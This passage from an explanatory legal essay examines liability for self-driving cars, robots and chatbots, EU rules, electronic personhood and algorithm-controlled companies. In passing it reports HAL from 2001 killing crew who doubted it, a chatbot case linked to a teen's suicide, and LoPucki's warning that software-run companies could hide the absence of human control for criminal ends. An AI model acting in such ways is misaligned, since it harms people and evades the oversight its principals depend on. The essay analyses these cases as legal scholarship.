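The states may not be able to collect them for long. A federal executive order directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June 2026 that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some of these laws. Tutt also wanted a single national standard instead of fifty state ones, but he expected a federal agency to enforce it.

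## Liability for self-driving cars and other autonomous machines

Even a self-driving car that an agency has approved will sometimes injure people, and somebody then has to pay. In 2014, Vladeck, a Georgetown law professor who had run the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection bureau, concluded that existing law could deal with almost every such accident. For the few that nobody can explain, he proposed holding all the companies that built the car liable together, even if none of them had done anything wrong.

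### Machines that people still control

Vladeck starts with machines such as surgical robots and autopilots. They may outperform people, but he regards them as tools because people decide in advance how they will behave or can take over the controls. Any liability therefore falls on the person or company behind them. Patients injured in robotic surgery have never claimed that the robot itself was liable. Courts took a similar view long before modern AI. *Sophisticated Robots* (Hubbard 2014) cites a 1949 decision that the operator of a plane "under robot control" was negligent because he had not kept a proper lookout.

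Vladeck argues that a self-driving car raises no new legal problem if someone can trace the accident to a mistake in its design, manufacture or instructions. He illustrates this by adapting a 1957 case in which a Mrs Arnold hurried into Canal Street in New Orleans without looking, and a car driven by a Mr Reuther hit her. The Louisiana court excused Reuther because a human being, "no matter how efficient, is not a mechanical robot". Vladeck expects that a court would have compared a driverless car with other driverless cars, which is a harder standard to meet.

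Suppose the industry expects a car to avoid anyone it can detect 12 feet away. If the car's sensors could detect Mrs Arnold at 15 feet and it still hit her, she would probably win. Now suppose the industry standard is 15 feet, and the sensors could detect her only at 12. Most driverless cars would have hit her too, so her case would depend on how the court defines a design defect.

Some states apply a "consumer expectations" test, which asks whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect. Publicity about the end of road accidents might help an injured pedestrian meet this test, but few people expect a car to stop for someone who runs out just in front of it. Other states apply a "risk-utility" test, under which she must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. She would need an engineer to testify that a car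 could stop in 12 feet, and probably an economist to testify that the accidents avoided would justify the expense. Vladeck thinks one injured person might not be able to afford these experts.

### Accidents that nobody can explain

Liability is harder to assign when a machine acts on information it has gathered itself, in a situation its makers did not anticipate. Vladeck builds his argument around the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL kills most of a spaceship's crew after they begin to doubt it. An employer is generally liable for what employees do at work, but not for what they do after abandoning the job for their own purposes. Vladeck argues that HAL had likewise stopped being anyone's agent. HAL's makers would be liable under existing law if bad programming caused the killings, but it is unclear who would be liable if the killings were an unforeseen result of teaching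 a machine to think.

His more realistic example again involves Mrs Arnold. The designers have instructed a car to avoid hitting people at all costs, even if it has to steer into a brick wall, because the car is strong enough to protect its passengers. When she runs into the road, the car brakes gently instead of steering into the wall. This avoids a collision with the car behind but injures her. Every part of the car is working properly. A jury might even approve of what the car did, since it slowed down while keeping its passengers safe.

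Courts can sometimes infer a defect that nobody has found. Toyota had received about 60,000 complaints of sudden acceleration, and so many similar failures suggested that the cars were at fault. The company paid $1.3 billion to settle claims over the cars' lost value and, after losing the Oklahoma trial, moved to settle some 400 injury cases. But inferring a defect requires a failure of the kind that defects ordinarily cause, so it is little help after a single, baffling accident. Vladeck concedes that such accidents may never happen.

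For any such accidents that do occur, Vladeck proposes strict liability "completely uncoupled from notions of fault". Courts usually justify strict liability by the unusual danger of an activity, but driverless cars should be safer than the cars they replace, so he gives other reasons. He argues that blameless victims should not bear the loss, and that companies can spread it among their customers through prices. He would also rather see money spent on compensation than on lawyers and experts, and he thinks companies can plan more easily for a predictable cost than for an uncertain search for fault. He calls the result "court-compelled insurance".

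Under ordinary law, the car's manufacturer would pay and then try to recover some of the money from its suppliers. It could not do so here, because it would have no evidence that any supplier's part was defective. Yet the parts most likely to fail without a trace are the sensors and software, which other companies may have made. Vladeck therefore adapts the "common enterprise" doctrine, which his old agency used against groups of related companies engaged in fraud. Each company in the group is jointly and severally liable for what the others do. In his version the companies need not be related, and need not have done anything wrong. It is enough that they worked on the same car. (He also considered making the car itself a legal person with its own insurance, an idea that the European Parliament later took up.)

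The proposal has two gaps. A court would have to decide that an accident was inexplicable before applying the rule, and the parties might hire the same expensive experts to argue about that. Vladeck also writes of people injured through no fault of their own, although Mrs Arnold had run into the road without looking. He does not say whether her carelessness should reduce her compensation, as it would in most American negligence cases.

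### Whether learning frees the designer

Scherer identified another argument a designer might use to escape liability. A "superseding cause" is a later event that the law considers important enough to free an earlier wrongdoer from responsibility. If a machine keeps learning after its sale, its behaviour depends partly on experiences that even the most careful designer could not predict or control. A court might decide that those experiences were a superseding cause of the harm.

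Scherer's example of machine originality is C-Path, a program that analysed breast cancer samples and found that the tissue around a tumour was a better guide to a patient's prospects than the cancer cells themselves, which contradicted medical opinion. He points out that developers intend such a machine to be able to surprise them, even if they do not intend a particular surprise. He still worried that courts would find it unfair to hold developers liable.

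As with the delivery robot that cut behind a van, the outcome depends on how broadly the court describes the harm. American courts generally don't require a defendant to have foreseen the exact sequence of events, as long as the injury was of the kind that made the defendant's conduct risky. Injury to a pedestrian in a collision is plainly of that kind, so the victim should usually win on this point.

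Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, cites Gabriel Weil, who would hold AI developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, and Maarten Herbosch, who would ask whether they could have foreseen the category of harm. Abungu adds that developers often choose designs that perform well over designs that people can understand, and let them run without supervision, so it would be unfair to let developers use the resulting unpredictability as a defence. Abungu is most concerned with the stage at which a judge decides whether the developer owed the victim a duty of care, because a victim who loses there may never reach a jury. Abungu would have judges accept at that stage that autonomous agents can foreseeably injure people through malfunction, misalignment or misuse. Whether the developer was careless, and whether the injury was too remote, would still depend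 on the facts.

This approach works well for cars, which can hurt people in only a few ways, but it is harder to apply to software with a wider range of uses. In one of Abungu's examples, an agent that controls household appliances starts a fire by turning on the stove while the resident is asleep. A fire is a foreseeable result of controlling a stove. But a general assistant with access to someone's computer, money and home could cause almost any harm, and a category that covered everything it might do would hardly limit liability.

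Courts could also divide the blame. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* suggests that an intervening cause will probably reduce a developer's share of liability without removing it. That makes sense if an owner tampered with the sensors, because the owner can pay the rest, but not if the cause is the machine's own experience, because then there is nobody to pay the rest.

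Self-driving cars have also developed differently from the machines Scherer had in mind. Companies generally train the driving software centrally and send the same version to every car, so individual cars do not change their own programs based on their trips. An update is hard to describe as a superseding cause when the company chose to install it.

Even a victim who proves the harm was foreseeable has to show what a careful company would have done differently, which may be impossible after an unexplained crash. Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, compares the victim's position under traditional law to that of someone hurt by a natural event. He would treat the machine rather like an employee, making whoever deployed it liable for wrongful harm it caused while doing its job. The victim would not have to identify a careless programmer,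 but courts would need a way to decide when a machine had behaved wrongfully.

### Three alternatives to Vladeck's rule

Hubbard, a tort specialist at the University of South Carolina, thinks existing law strikes a fair balance between safety and innovation. He worries about excessive caution as well as injuries. Engineers often keep dangerous robots behind barriers, or keep a person in control, which is safe but prevents robots and people from working closely together. He rejects no-fault compensation schemes, and he also opposes legal immunity for robot makers, of the kind Calo once suggested for "open" robots, because he regards it as a subsidy. Under his approach, companies would continue to pay when a defective product hurt someone but would not have to insure against every accident.

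Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, also sees no need to overturn conventional liability. His advice is to "let the robot speak for itself", a play on *res ipsa loquitur*. A self-driving car can record what its sensors detected and when it braked, which is usually better evidence than a witness's account. Vladeck likewise expected a car's own data to explain many accidents. However, the records may show that the car braked late without showing why, and the company being sued usually holds them.

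Abbott (2018) argues in *The Reasonable Computer* that the law discourages companies from replacing people with safer machines, because people pay only for accidents they cause carelessly, while suppliers of machines are strictly liable, meaning they pay whether or not anyone was careless. If human drivers in a town caused ten crashes a year, each costing $2 million, and were careless in four of them, they would owe $8 million. If self-driving cars caused only five such crashes, their suppliers would owe $10 million because they would be liable for all five.

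Abbott would therefore apply a negligence test if the supplier could show that its machine was safer than a reasonable person. The court would assess the machine's actions much as it would a human driver's, without asking whether the design was defective. The supplier would still pay if the machine failed the test. If a reasonable person would have avoided two of the five crashes, the suppliers in the example would owe $4 million, and the victims of the other three crashes would get nothing.

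Once machines were safer than people and practical to use, Abbott would also judge people by what a computer would have done, so a driver who reacted as fast as humanly possible could still be liable. He accepts that this would eventually make human drivers almost strictly liable, and thinks it would encourage them to stop driving. He returned to the idea in a chapter of his 2020 book.

Abbott's description of current law is too simple, because only manufacturing defects lead to fully strict liability. Mrs Arnold could easily lose a design case against a company that he would call strictly liable. His test might even help her, because she could compare the car's driving with a person's instead of having to propose a better design.

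In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, observes that every car in a fleet runs the same driving software. The fleet therefore behaves much like one very experienced driver, and a court can judge it by its overall record rather than by a single crash. If thorough testing shows that the fleet is reasonably safe and the manufacturer warns buyers about the remaining risk, he argues, the manufacturer should not be liable for a crash in which the system performed as designed. It would still be strictly liable for malfunctions, such as a programming bug or a broken sensor.

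Abbott's and Geistfeld's proposals could lead to different results in Calo's example of a car that chooses wrongly between hitting a shopping trolley and a pushchair. Abbott would make the supplier pay, since a careful person would have spared the pushchair. Geistfeld might not, if the choice was a rare error by software with an excellent record. Fleet data are better evidence than a single crash of whether the software makes roads safer, but relying on them could leave the family without compensation from the supplier. The data also take a long time to collect, as the calculations behind Tutt's approval standard showed.

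### A $2 million crash

Suppose a driverless car hits a pedestrian lawfully crossing the road, causing a loss of $2 million. One company assembled the car, and others supplied the driving software, the sensors and the onboard computer. Investigators can tell from the records that the car braked late, but every part met its specifications and they cannot explain the delay.

Under Vladeck's rule, the pedestrian could collect the full $2 million from any of the four companies. Vladeck gives no formula for dividing the loss among them, but equal shares would be $500,000 each. If the sensor company were bankrupt, the other three would pay about $667,000 each, and the pedestrian would still collect the full amount.

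Under ordinary product liability, the pedestrian would have to prove that the car was defective. If experts cost $400,000 and the chance of winning was 25%, a lawyer who took a third of any award, and paid for the experts if the case failed, could expect about $167,000 in fees and $300,000 in losses. The pedestrian might therefore be unable to find a lawyer.

Abbott's test would be easier to meet, because the court would only have to decide whether a careful driver would have braked sooner. Under Geistfeld's approach, if the fleet had a good record, the pedestrian would probably get nothing from the four companies and would have to rely on insurance. The pedestrian could still argue that the unexplained delay was itself a malfunction.

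| Rule | Who pays | What someone must prove | What it encourages | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vladeck: common enterprise | All the companies that built the car | The car caused the injury, and nobody can reasonably trace it to a defect | Good records and careful choice of partners | $2 million from any of the four |
| Hubbard: existing product liability | The maker or seller of a defective car or part | A defect caused the injury | Fixing defects that victims can afford to prove | Probably nothing |
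| Abbott: negligence of the machine | The car's suppliers | The supplier proves the machine is safer than a reasonable person; the victim proves it acted carelessly | Replacing people with safer machines | $2 million if a careful driver would have stopped |
| Geistfeld: fleet-wide record | The manufacturer, if the fleet is unreasonably dangerous or the car malfunctioned | Poor fleet safety, inadequate warnings or a malfunction | Thorough testing and disclosure of remaining risks | Probably nothing from the suppliers |

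The cost of Vladeck's rule to manufacturers depends on how often the crashes it covers happen. If a fleet of 100,000 cars had two a year, they would cost $4 million in total, or $40 a car, which manufacturers could add to the price without putting off many buyers. If there were hundreds of similar crashes, courts could infer a defect from the pattern under existing law, as they did with Toyota. The rule is therefore either cheap or largely unnecessary, which is a good argument for adopting it for cars. The argument does not work for a system whose first serious failure could be a catastrophe, a problem that later writers on tort law and AI took up.

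Legislatures could also combine these approaches. *Liability for Robots I* describes the legal problems that robot accidents pose for policymakers. Its companion paper uses an economic model to propose combining negligence rules with strict liability for manufacturers to create the best incentives.

### Who belongs to the enterprise

Scholars had noticed the problem of multiple suppliers before Vladeck wrote. In *Regulation of Liability For Risks of Physical Injury From “Sophisticated Robots”*, his notes on the 2012 We Robot conference, Blackman (2012) records a discussion of Hubbard's draft in which the philosopher Samir Chopra warned that courts would find it hard to allocate fault among several component makers. Chopra suggested that victims might ask legislatures to ease their burden of proof.

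Scherer doubted that Vladeck's common enterprise doctrine could solve this. Courts normally find a common enterprise where companies share managers, offices, money or advertising, but the makers of an AI system's components may never have heard of one another. Someone may have written a piece of code years before the car existed, for a different purpose. Scherer therefore kept joint and several liability in his own scheme but dropped the term "common enterprise".

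Vladeck had already said that his version would not require the companies to work together, so the objection is partly to the name. But a court would still need to decide who had worked on the car. The sensor company knew where its product was going and could have bought insurance or charged more. A volunteer who improved a free image-recognition library didn't know the code would end up in the car, and could lose everything if the pedestrian chose to collect the whole $2 million from that person. A workable rule would cover companies that knowingly supplied parts for the car and exclude people who gave their code away. It would also need to protect small suppliers, or carmakers might buy only from companies rich enough to share a large judgment.

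### Verdicts on driver assistance and chatbots

The best-known American verdicts so far concern driver-assistance systems, which require a person to stay alert, so these cars are still tools in Vladeck's terms. Tesla won two trials over its Autopilot system in California in 2023 but lost a larger case in Florida in 2025. The Florida case arose from a 2019 crash in Key Largo, where a driver using Autopilot bent down to look for his dropped phone. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

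In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami blamed the driver for 67% of the harm and Tesla for 33%. The plaintiffs had argued that Autopilot's design was defective, partly because Tesla let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for, and that the company's warnings were inadequate. The jury assessed the victims' losses at $129 million. Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability, under which the victims could have recovered the full amount from Tesla, so the company's share was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million to punish Tesla, which said it would appeal. The verdict supports Hubbard's view that existing law can deal with sophisticated machines.

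Accidents in which no person was driving would test the competing theories better, but companies have often settled these cases. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona, and the company settled with her family within two weeks. A motorcyclist who sued General Motors that year accused one of its self-driving cars of negligent driving, which is close to the claim that Abbott would allow. That case also settled. Settlements compensate victims quickly but leave other courts no ruling to follow.

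Courts hearing lawsuits over chatbots have had to decide whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. The judge also allowed her to pursue Google as the alleged supplier of a component. Abungu cites the case as a sign that courts are becoming more open to treating AI systems as products. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

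Negligence claims have had mixed results. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT generated a false accusation of embezzlement against a radio host, Mark Walters. The court found, among other things, that Walters had not shown the company was careless. The airline could easily have checked its fares policy, but it is harder to say what OpenAI should have done to prevent one particular false statement.

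### Europe's directive and America's bills

The European Union has done more to ease the victim's burden. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. That exemption would protect a volunteer who worked on an open-source image-recognition library. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products put on the market after that date.

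Victims still have to prove a defect, damage and a connection between them. But a court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, or where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect was likely. The company can try to disprove the presumption.

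The directive also requires courts to consider the effect of a product's ability to learn after sale when deciding whether it is defective. Under the preamble, a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. A company generally cannot avoid liability by arguing that a defect arose later if the defect came from an update under the company's control. These rules largely defeat Scherer's superseding-cause argument in European product claims. But a manufacturer can still defend itself by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state has removed that defence.

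In the $2 million crash, the pedestrian could probably rely on one of these presumptions against the carmaker. The directive makes companies jointly and severally liable if each is responsible for the same damage, but the software, sensor and computer companies would pay only if their own components were defective. The directive therefore gives the victim much of what Vladeck wanted without treating the companies as a common enterprise.

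The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. Someone harmed by a company's careless use of a sound product must therefore rely on national negligence law, which varies by country.

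Under a 2018 British law, the insurer pays the victim when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. This is simpler for the pedestrian than Vladeck's scheme, because the pedestrian does not have to sue four technology companies or show that the accident is inexplicable. The law also reduces the payment if the victim was partly to blame, which settles the question Vladeck left open about Mrs Arnold.

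The United States has no comparable federal law, and Congress has not passed either of two bills that senators introduced in 2025. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September, would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court over defective designs or inadequate warnings. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June, would instead protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers disclose enough about how the systems work.

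California has barred one of the arguments that worried Scherer. Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system there cannot defend itself by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still present evidence about causation and other people's fault, and argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

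## The European Parliament's proposal for electronic persons

Vladeck briefly suggested that a self-driving car could be a legal person with its own insurance. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study a similar idea for robots in general. The Parliament's resolution of February 16, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (European Parliament, 2017), lists several ways to compensate people harmed by robots. One is to treat the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The Parliament cannot propose EU laws itself, so it could only ask the Commission to do so.

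### From RoboLaw to the resolution

The Parliament drew on RoboLaw, a project that brought together experts in law, engineering and philosophy in 2012 to study how European law should treat robots. The project cost €1.9 million, of which the Commission paid €1.4 million, according to The Economist's *Robot jurisprudence* (2014). The researchers published their guidelines on September 22, 2014, and presented them at the Parliament two days later.

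The project's researchers found that robots had no legal personality in any of the countries they studied. A legislature could grant it, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, but it would have to register the robots, find a way for them to own property and decide who would represent them in court.

Andrea Bertolini and Erica Palmerini, who both worked on RoboLaw, wrote a paper for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, published in *Upcoming Issues of EU Law* (Heusel, Ballesteros and colleagues, 2014). They mainly recommended changes to insurance law for driverless cars. For artificial limbs, they recommended a no-fault fund, because so few people use them that insurance would be hard to buy. They considered legal personality only for personal care robots, which might help an elderly person at home or go out to do the shopping. Such a robot would face so many situations that its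 maker might escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect in advance. An injured person might also be unable to prove that the robot had malfunctioned.

Bertolini, who wrote this part of the paper, suggested giving the robot its own capital, as a company has, so that it could pay claims. The idea was a practical device that did not depend on robots being conscious or independent. Bertolini conceded that insurance could achieve some of the same results.

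In January 2015 the committee set up a working group on robotics. Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, produced a draft report in May 2016, also called *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2016). Parts of it closely follow RoboLaw's wording, including a passage on why existing law cannot hold robots themselves liable for "acts or omissions that cause damage to third parties". But Delvaux gave a different reason for considering legal personality, arguing that the more autonomous robots become, the less they can be treated as tools and the more urgent it is to decide their legal status. Bertolini and Palmerini had advised the Parliament to base new rules mainly on how a machine affects people, rather than on whether it can learn or act autonomously. On that approach, a simple care robot might need a compensation scheme more than a highly intelligent vacuum cleaner does.

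The Parliament toned down the draft before adopting it. Delvaux had proposed electronic persons with "specific rights and obligations". The final text omits the rights and postpones the idea to "the long run". Delvaux had also proposed that other parties should bear less responsibility as a robot became more autonomous. The Parliament reversed this, so that whoever trained the robot would bear more responsibility as its autonomy increased. It added that, for the time being, a human, not a robot, must be responsible.

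### What the Parliament asked for

The preamble mentions that AI might eventually surpass human intellect, but the main requests concern ordinary accidents:

- An EU-wide register of advanced robots, for the categories that needed one. Each robot would have a number linking it to a compensation fund. Anyone dealing with the robot could look up who had paid into the fund and how much it would pay for damage to property.
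- Compulsory insurance for some categories of robot. Car insurance covers mistakes by drivers, but this insurance would have to take account of everyone who might be responsible, from the programmer to the owner.
- A compensation fund for victims whom no insurance covered. The Commission would consider whether people who paid into the fund should have limited liability in return.
- A European agency for robotics and AI, with its own budget, to give expert advice, monitor robots across different industries and recommend rules.
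- A study of electronic personality for the most sophisticated autonomous robots.

The proposed agency resembled Calo's advisory commission more than Tutt's regulator, since it would have recommended rules without enforcing them. The Parliament also wanted advanced robots to carry a "black box" recording their actions and the logic behind them, and accident investigators to have access to the source code. Both measures would help victims prove their cases under existing law.

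Robohub's *Law-abiding robots*, a comment on Delvaux's draft, warned that compulsory insurance would pass much of the responsibility to insurers, who already feared that many autonomous cars might fail at once. Simultaneous failures would also be a problem for a compensation fund. If the owners of 10,000 delivery robots each paid €500 a year, the fund would have €5 million, more than enough to cover thirty separate accidents costing €100,000 each. But if a faulty software update caused 200 such accidents in a day, the victims would need €20 million, and the fund would have only a quarter of that.

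### How an electronic person would pay a claim

The Parliament did not explain how an electronic person would pay a claim, but the comparison with companies suggests the main steps. Suppose the delivery firm registers its pavement robot as an electronic person. The firm gives the robot €50,000 and buys it insurance that covers up to €100,000. Customers pay the robot for deliveries. As Bertolini suggested, the robot passes part of this income to the firm as a dividend and keeps the rest for future claims. After two years it has saved €10,000.

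The robot then hits a pedestrian, whose losses come to €200,000. The pedestrian sues the robot, and a representative named in the register defends the case. Suppose the robot is strictly liable, so the pedestrian wins. The insurer pays €100,000, the robot's account supplies €60,000, and the sale of the machine raises €5,000. The pedestrian has received €165,000, and the robot has nothing left. The delivery firm bears most of the cost that the insurer did not cover, since it supplied the capital and will receive no more dividends.

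If the robot were an ordinary company, the firm would normally lose only what it had invested, and the pedestrian would not receive the last €35,000. Delvaux's draft would have allowed such a limit for damage to property but not for injuries. The Parliament likewise said that the law should not restrict compensation for injuries merely because a robot had caused them. Someone would therefore have to pay the €35,000. A general compensation fund could do so, but neither text specifies who would pay without one.

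The pedestrian could also sue the firm for its own negligence. If that failed, a court might "pierce the corporate veil", which means disregarding the separate legal person and making its owners pay. American courts rarely do this unless the owners have mixed the company's money with their own or used the company for fraud. Giving the company too little money is often not enough to make them liable. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian severely injured by a New York taxi sued a man who had allegedly divided his fleet among ten companies. Each company had two cabs, and each cab carried only the $10,000 of insurance that the law required. New York's highest court held that these facts alone did not make him personally liable.

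A victim's position would therefore depend on whether the claim against the robot replaced claims against people or added to them. If it added to them, the pedestrian could only gain. If it replaced them, the pedestrian would lose the chance of collecting €200,000 from the firm but receive €165,000 from the robot. Ignoring legal costs, the pedestrian would be better off on average unless the chance of winning against the firm was above 82.5%. If the robot had only €20,000 and no insurance, the pedestrian would be worse off with any chance above 10%, so the robot's legal status matters less than the assets the law requires it to have.

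### Companies controlled by software

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 and 2015 that American law already allowed something close to an electronic person. Many American businesses are limited liability companies (LLCs), which are legal persons. An LLC's owners, called members, have great freedom to decide how to run it and set out the rules in an operating agreement.

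In Bayern's method, a person forms an LLC as its only member and adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides. The person then withdraws, leaving the company with no members. The program is not a legal person, but through the company it can in effect own a robot or hire a lawyer.

In *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, Bayern and colleagues (2017) call the underlying idea the "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle". It holds that an agreement can treat the state or actions of any physical system as a company's own acts. For example, an operating agreement might commit a delivery company to accept every order that its program marks as profitable. Bayern and colleagues also look for ways to use the method under English, German and Swiss law.

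The most doubtful step is the member's withdrawal. Under a model statute that many states have used, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change, because the statute does not list it among the rules that members must keep. A judge could reply that the legislature never intended to allow a company without members, and that an agreement needs somebody to agree to it. Bayern defends his reading of the statutes against such doubts in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019). Two LLCs might also avoid the problem by becoming each other's only member.

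Even if the courts accepted the company, it would have trouble opening a bank account, because American banks generally have to identify a person who controls a company first. It would be simpler for a human member to stay and let the program make every decision. The company would then clearly be valid, although the member could take back control. According to Lynn LoPucki's *Algorithmic entities* (2018), an article in the legal newspaper *Daily Journal*, legal scholars agreed by April 2018 that anyone could lawfully put an algorithm in control of a company.

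LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, accepted Bayern's argument and found it alarming. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) argued that companies without human controllers would have their greatest advantage over companies run by people in crime and terrorism, because a court cannot send a program to prison. A company would also give the program an identity, so that it could trade and grow rich without anyone realising that no human was in charge.

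LoPucki thought company law made it hard to prevent algorithms from controlling companies. Most types of company around the world can lawfully have an algorithm in sole control, and a company can easily move to another country's legal system. Governments, especially in the United States, often don't know who controls the companies they register. They also compete for registrations, so a state that banned algorithmic control would lose registrations to other states.

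The warning's point about secrecy applies to any criminal who hides behind a company, whether or not software runs it. In 2021 Congress passed a law requiring many small companies to tell the government who owned or controlled them. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which restored much of the secrecy that worried LoPucki. In 2021 Wyoming let some companies register as "algorithmically managed", but only if someone could update the software.

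### The open letter and the comparison with companies

Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, advised the Parliament against electronic personality while it was considering Delvaux's draft. She pointed out that a company can act only because people act for it. If people also acted for the robot, she argued, its personality would achieve nothing. If nobody did, a machine with no consciousness or will would have to take part in legal life by itself, which she considered impossible. She thought insurance and a compensation fund would do more for victims.

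Nevejans also feared that legal personality would bring unwanted rights, and that a care robot, for example, might demand a salary before looking after anyone. This objection is weaker, because a legislature can choose which rights to give a legal person. Companies, for example, can own property but cannot vote or marry.

In 2018 Nevejans wrote an open letter urging the Commission to reject the idea (RENFORCE Blog, 2018). The first 156 signatories came from 14 countries and included computer scientists, law professors and company heads (Delcker, 2018, *Europe divided over robot ‘personhood’*). They called electronic personality "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (quoted in Cuddy, 2018, *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*) and thought that science fiction had distorted the Parliament's view of robots. They also argued that no existing kind of legal person was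 a suitable model, because treating a robot like a human being would give it human rights, while companies and trusts both need people to run them.

The signatories feared that manufacturers would escape responsibility. Nevejans told Delcker that legal personality would "erase the responsibility of manufacturers". Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, called the Parliament's position "a slimy way" for manufacturers to avoid responsibility.

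Delvaux replied that the Parliament had asked only for a study, and that the experts had read only part of her report. According to *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* (Hansens, 2018), she personally preferred to hold responsible whoever was best placed to prevent the risk. The final text supports her, since it makes a human responsible for the time being. But the critics' fear had some basis, because the same list of options includes limited liability for manufacturers who pay into a fund, and a manufacturer could use robots with few assets much as the New York taxi owner used his companies.

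Supporters of electronic personality argued that company law already deals with this danger. Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan, told Delcker that robots should have a legal personality "like companies have". Pope Innocent IV granted legal personality to monasteries as early as the thirteenth century. Lawmakers can require a company to hold insurance or minimum capital, and can stop it from paying out money it needs for its debts. Courts can make the owners pay if they abuse the company. Lawmakers could apply the same rules to robots.

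This is a good answer to the claim that a robot could never be a legal person, but it is less reassuring about whether victims would be compensated. A bank that lends to a company can ask the owners for a guarantee, but a pedestrian injured by a robot has no chance to negotiate one beforehand. For similar reasons, the legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argued in 1991 that shareholders should have to pay for injuries their company causes, even beyond what they invested. Firms can also already create a separate legal person for each robot by forming a company for it. Electronic personality would help victims only if the law required robots to hold more money or insurance than such companies, and lawmakers could impose that requirement without creating a new kind of legal person. The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, told the EU that the principles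 of transport and insurance law were sufficient, and rejected legal personality for robots for at least the next 10 to 15 years.

### What became of the requests

The Commission must give reasons when it refuses a request of this kind, according to the law firm Dentons. The Commission never proposed electronic personality. An expert group it had appointed concluded in 2019 that this was unnecessary, because existing people and organisations could and should answer for the harm. The Parliament also abandoned the idea, and in October 2020 it asked for new liability rules that would begin by making clear that AI systems have neither legal personality nor a human conscience.

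In 2020 the Parliament still wanted operators of high-risk AI systems to be insured, and proposed making them strictly liable, with compensation of up to €2 million for death or injury. The Commission included neither strict liability nor compulsory insurance in its proposed AI Liability Directive, which it later abandoned. The EU did not create a compensation fund for robots either.

European law already requires insurance for motor vehicles, including self-driving cars, and provides for funds to compensate people hit by uninsured ones. But this law covers only vehicles designed to exceed 25 km/h, or 14 km/h if they weigh more than 25 kg. It doesn't cover a pavement robot that travels at walking pace, and each country can decide whether such a robot needs insurance.

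The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to register many high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, in a public database. The database covers types of system, not individual machines, and has no link to insurance or a fund. A delivery robot would generally not appear in it, so the injured pedestrian could not use it to find out who would pay. The EU has also adopted new safety rules for robots in its Machinery Regulation. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* contrasts these rules, which apply to humans, with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which robots themselves had to obey.

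The closest successor to the proposed agency is the AI Office, which the Commission set up in 2024. It is part of the Commission rather than a separate agency, and it mainly supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. It can demand information from developers and test their models. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Parliament had wanted a body with expertise in robots, but had not asked for powers like these. National authorities still do most of the supervision of robots.

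In the United States, Idaho ruled out legal personality for AI by statute in 2022, and Utah did so in 2024. Legislators in Missouri and Ohio introduced more detailed bills in 2025, and Oklahoma legislators considered a ban in 2026. The Ohio bill, H.B. 469, would declare that AI systems are not sentient, prevent them from owning property or marrying, and make people responsible for harm the systems cause.

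A law that only denies legal personality to AI would not stop Bayern's method, because the company is the legal person and the software controls it. The Ohio bill would also bar AI systems from serving as directors, officers or managers of a company, but a human manager could still approve whatever the program decided.

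## How far the legal writers dealt with loss of control and catastrophe

Lawsuits, compensation funds and electronic persons with their own bank accounts all deal with harm that has already happened. They work only if somebody can still switch the machine off, the courts are open and the damage is small enough to pay for. The AI safety community worried about disasters in which these conditions would not hold.

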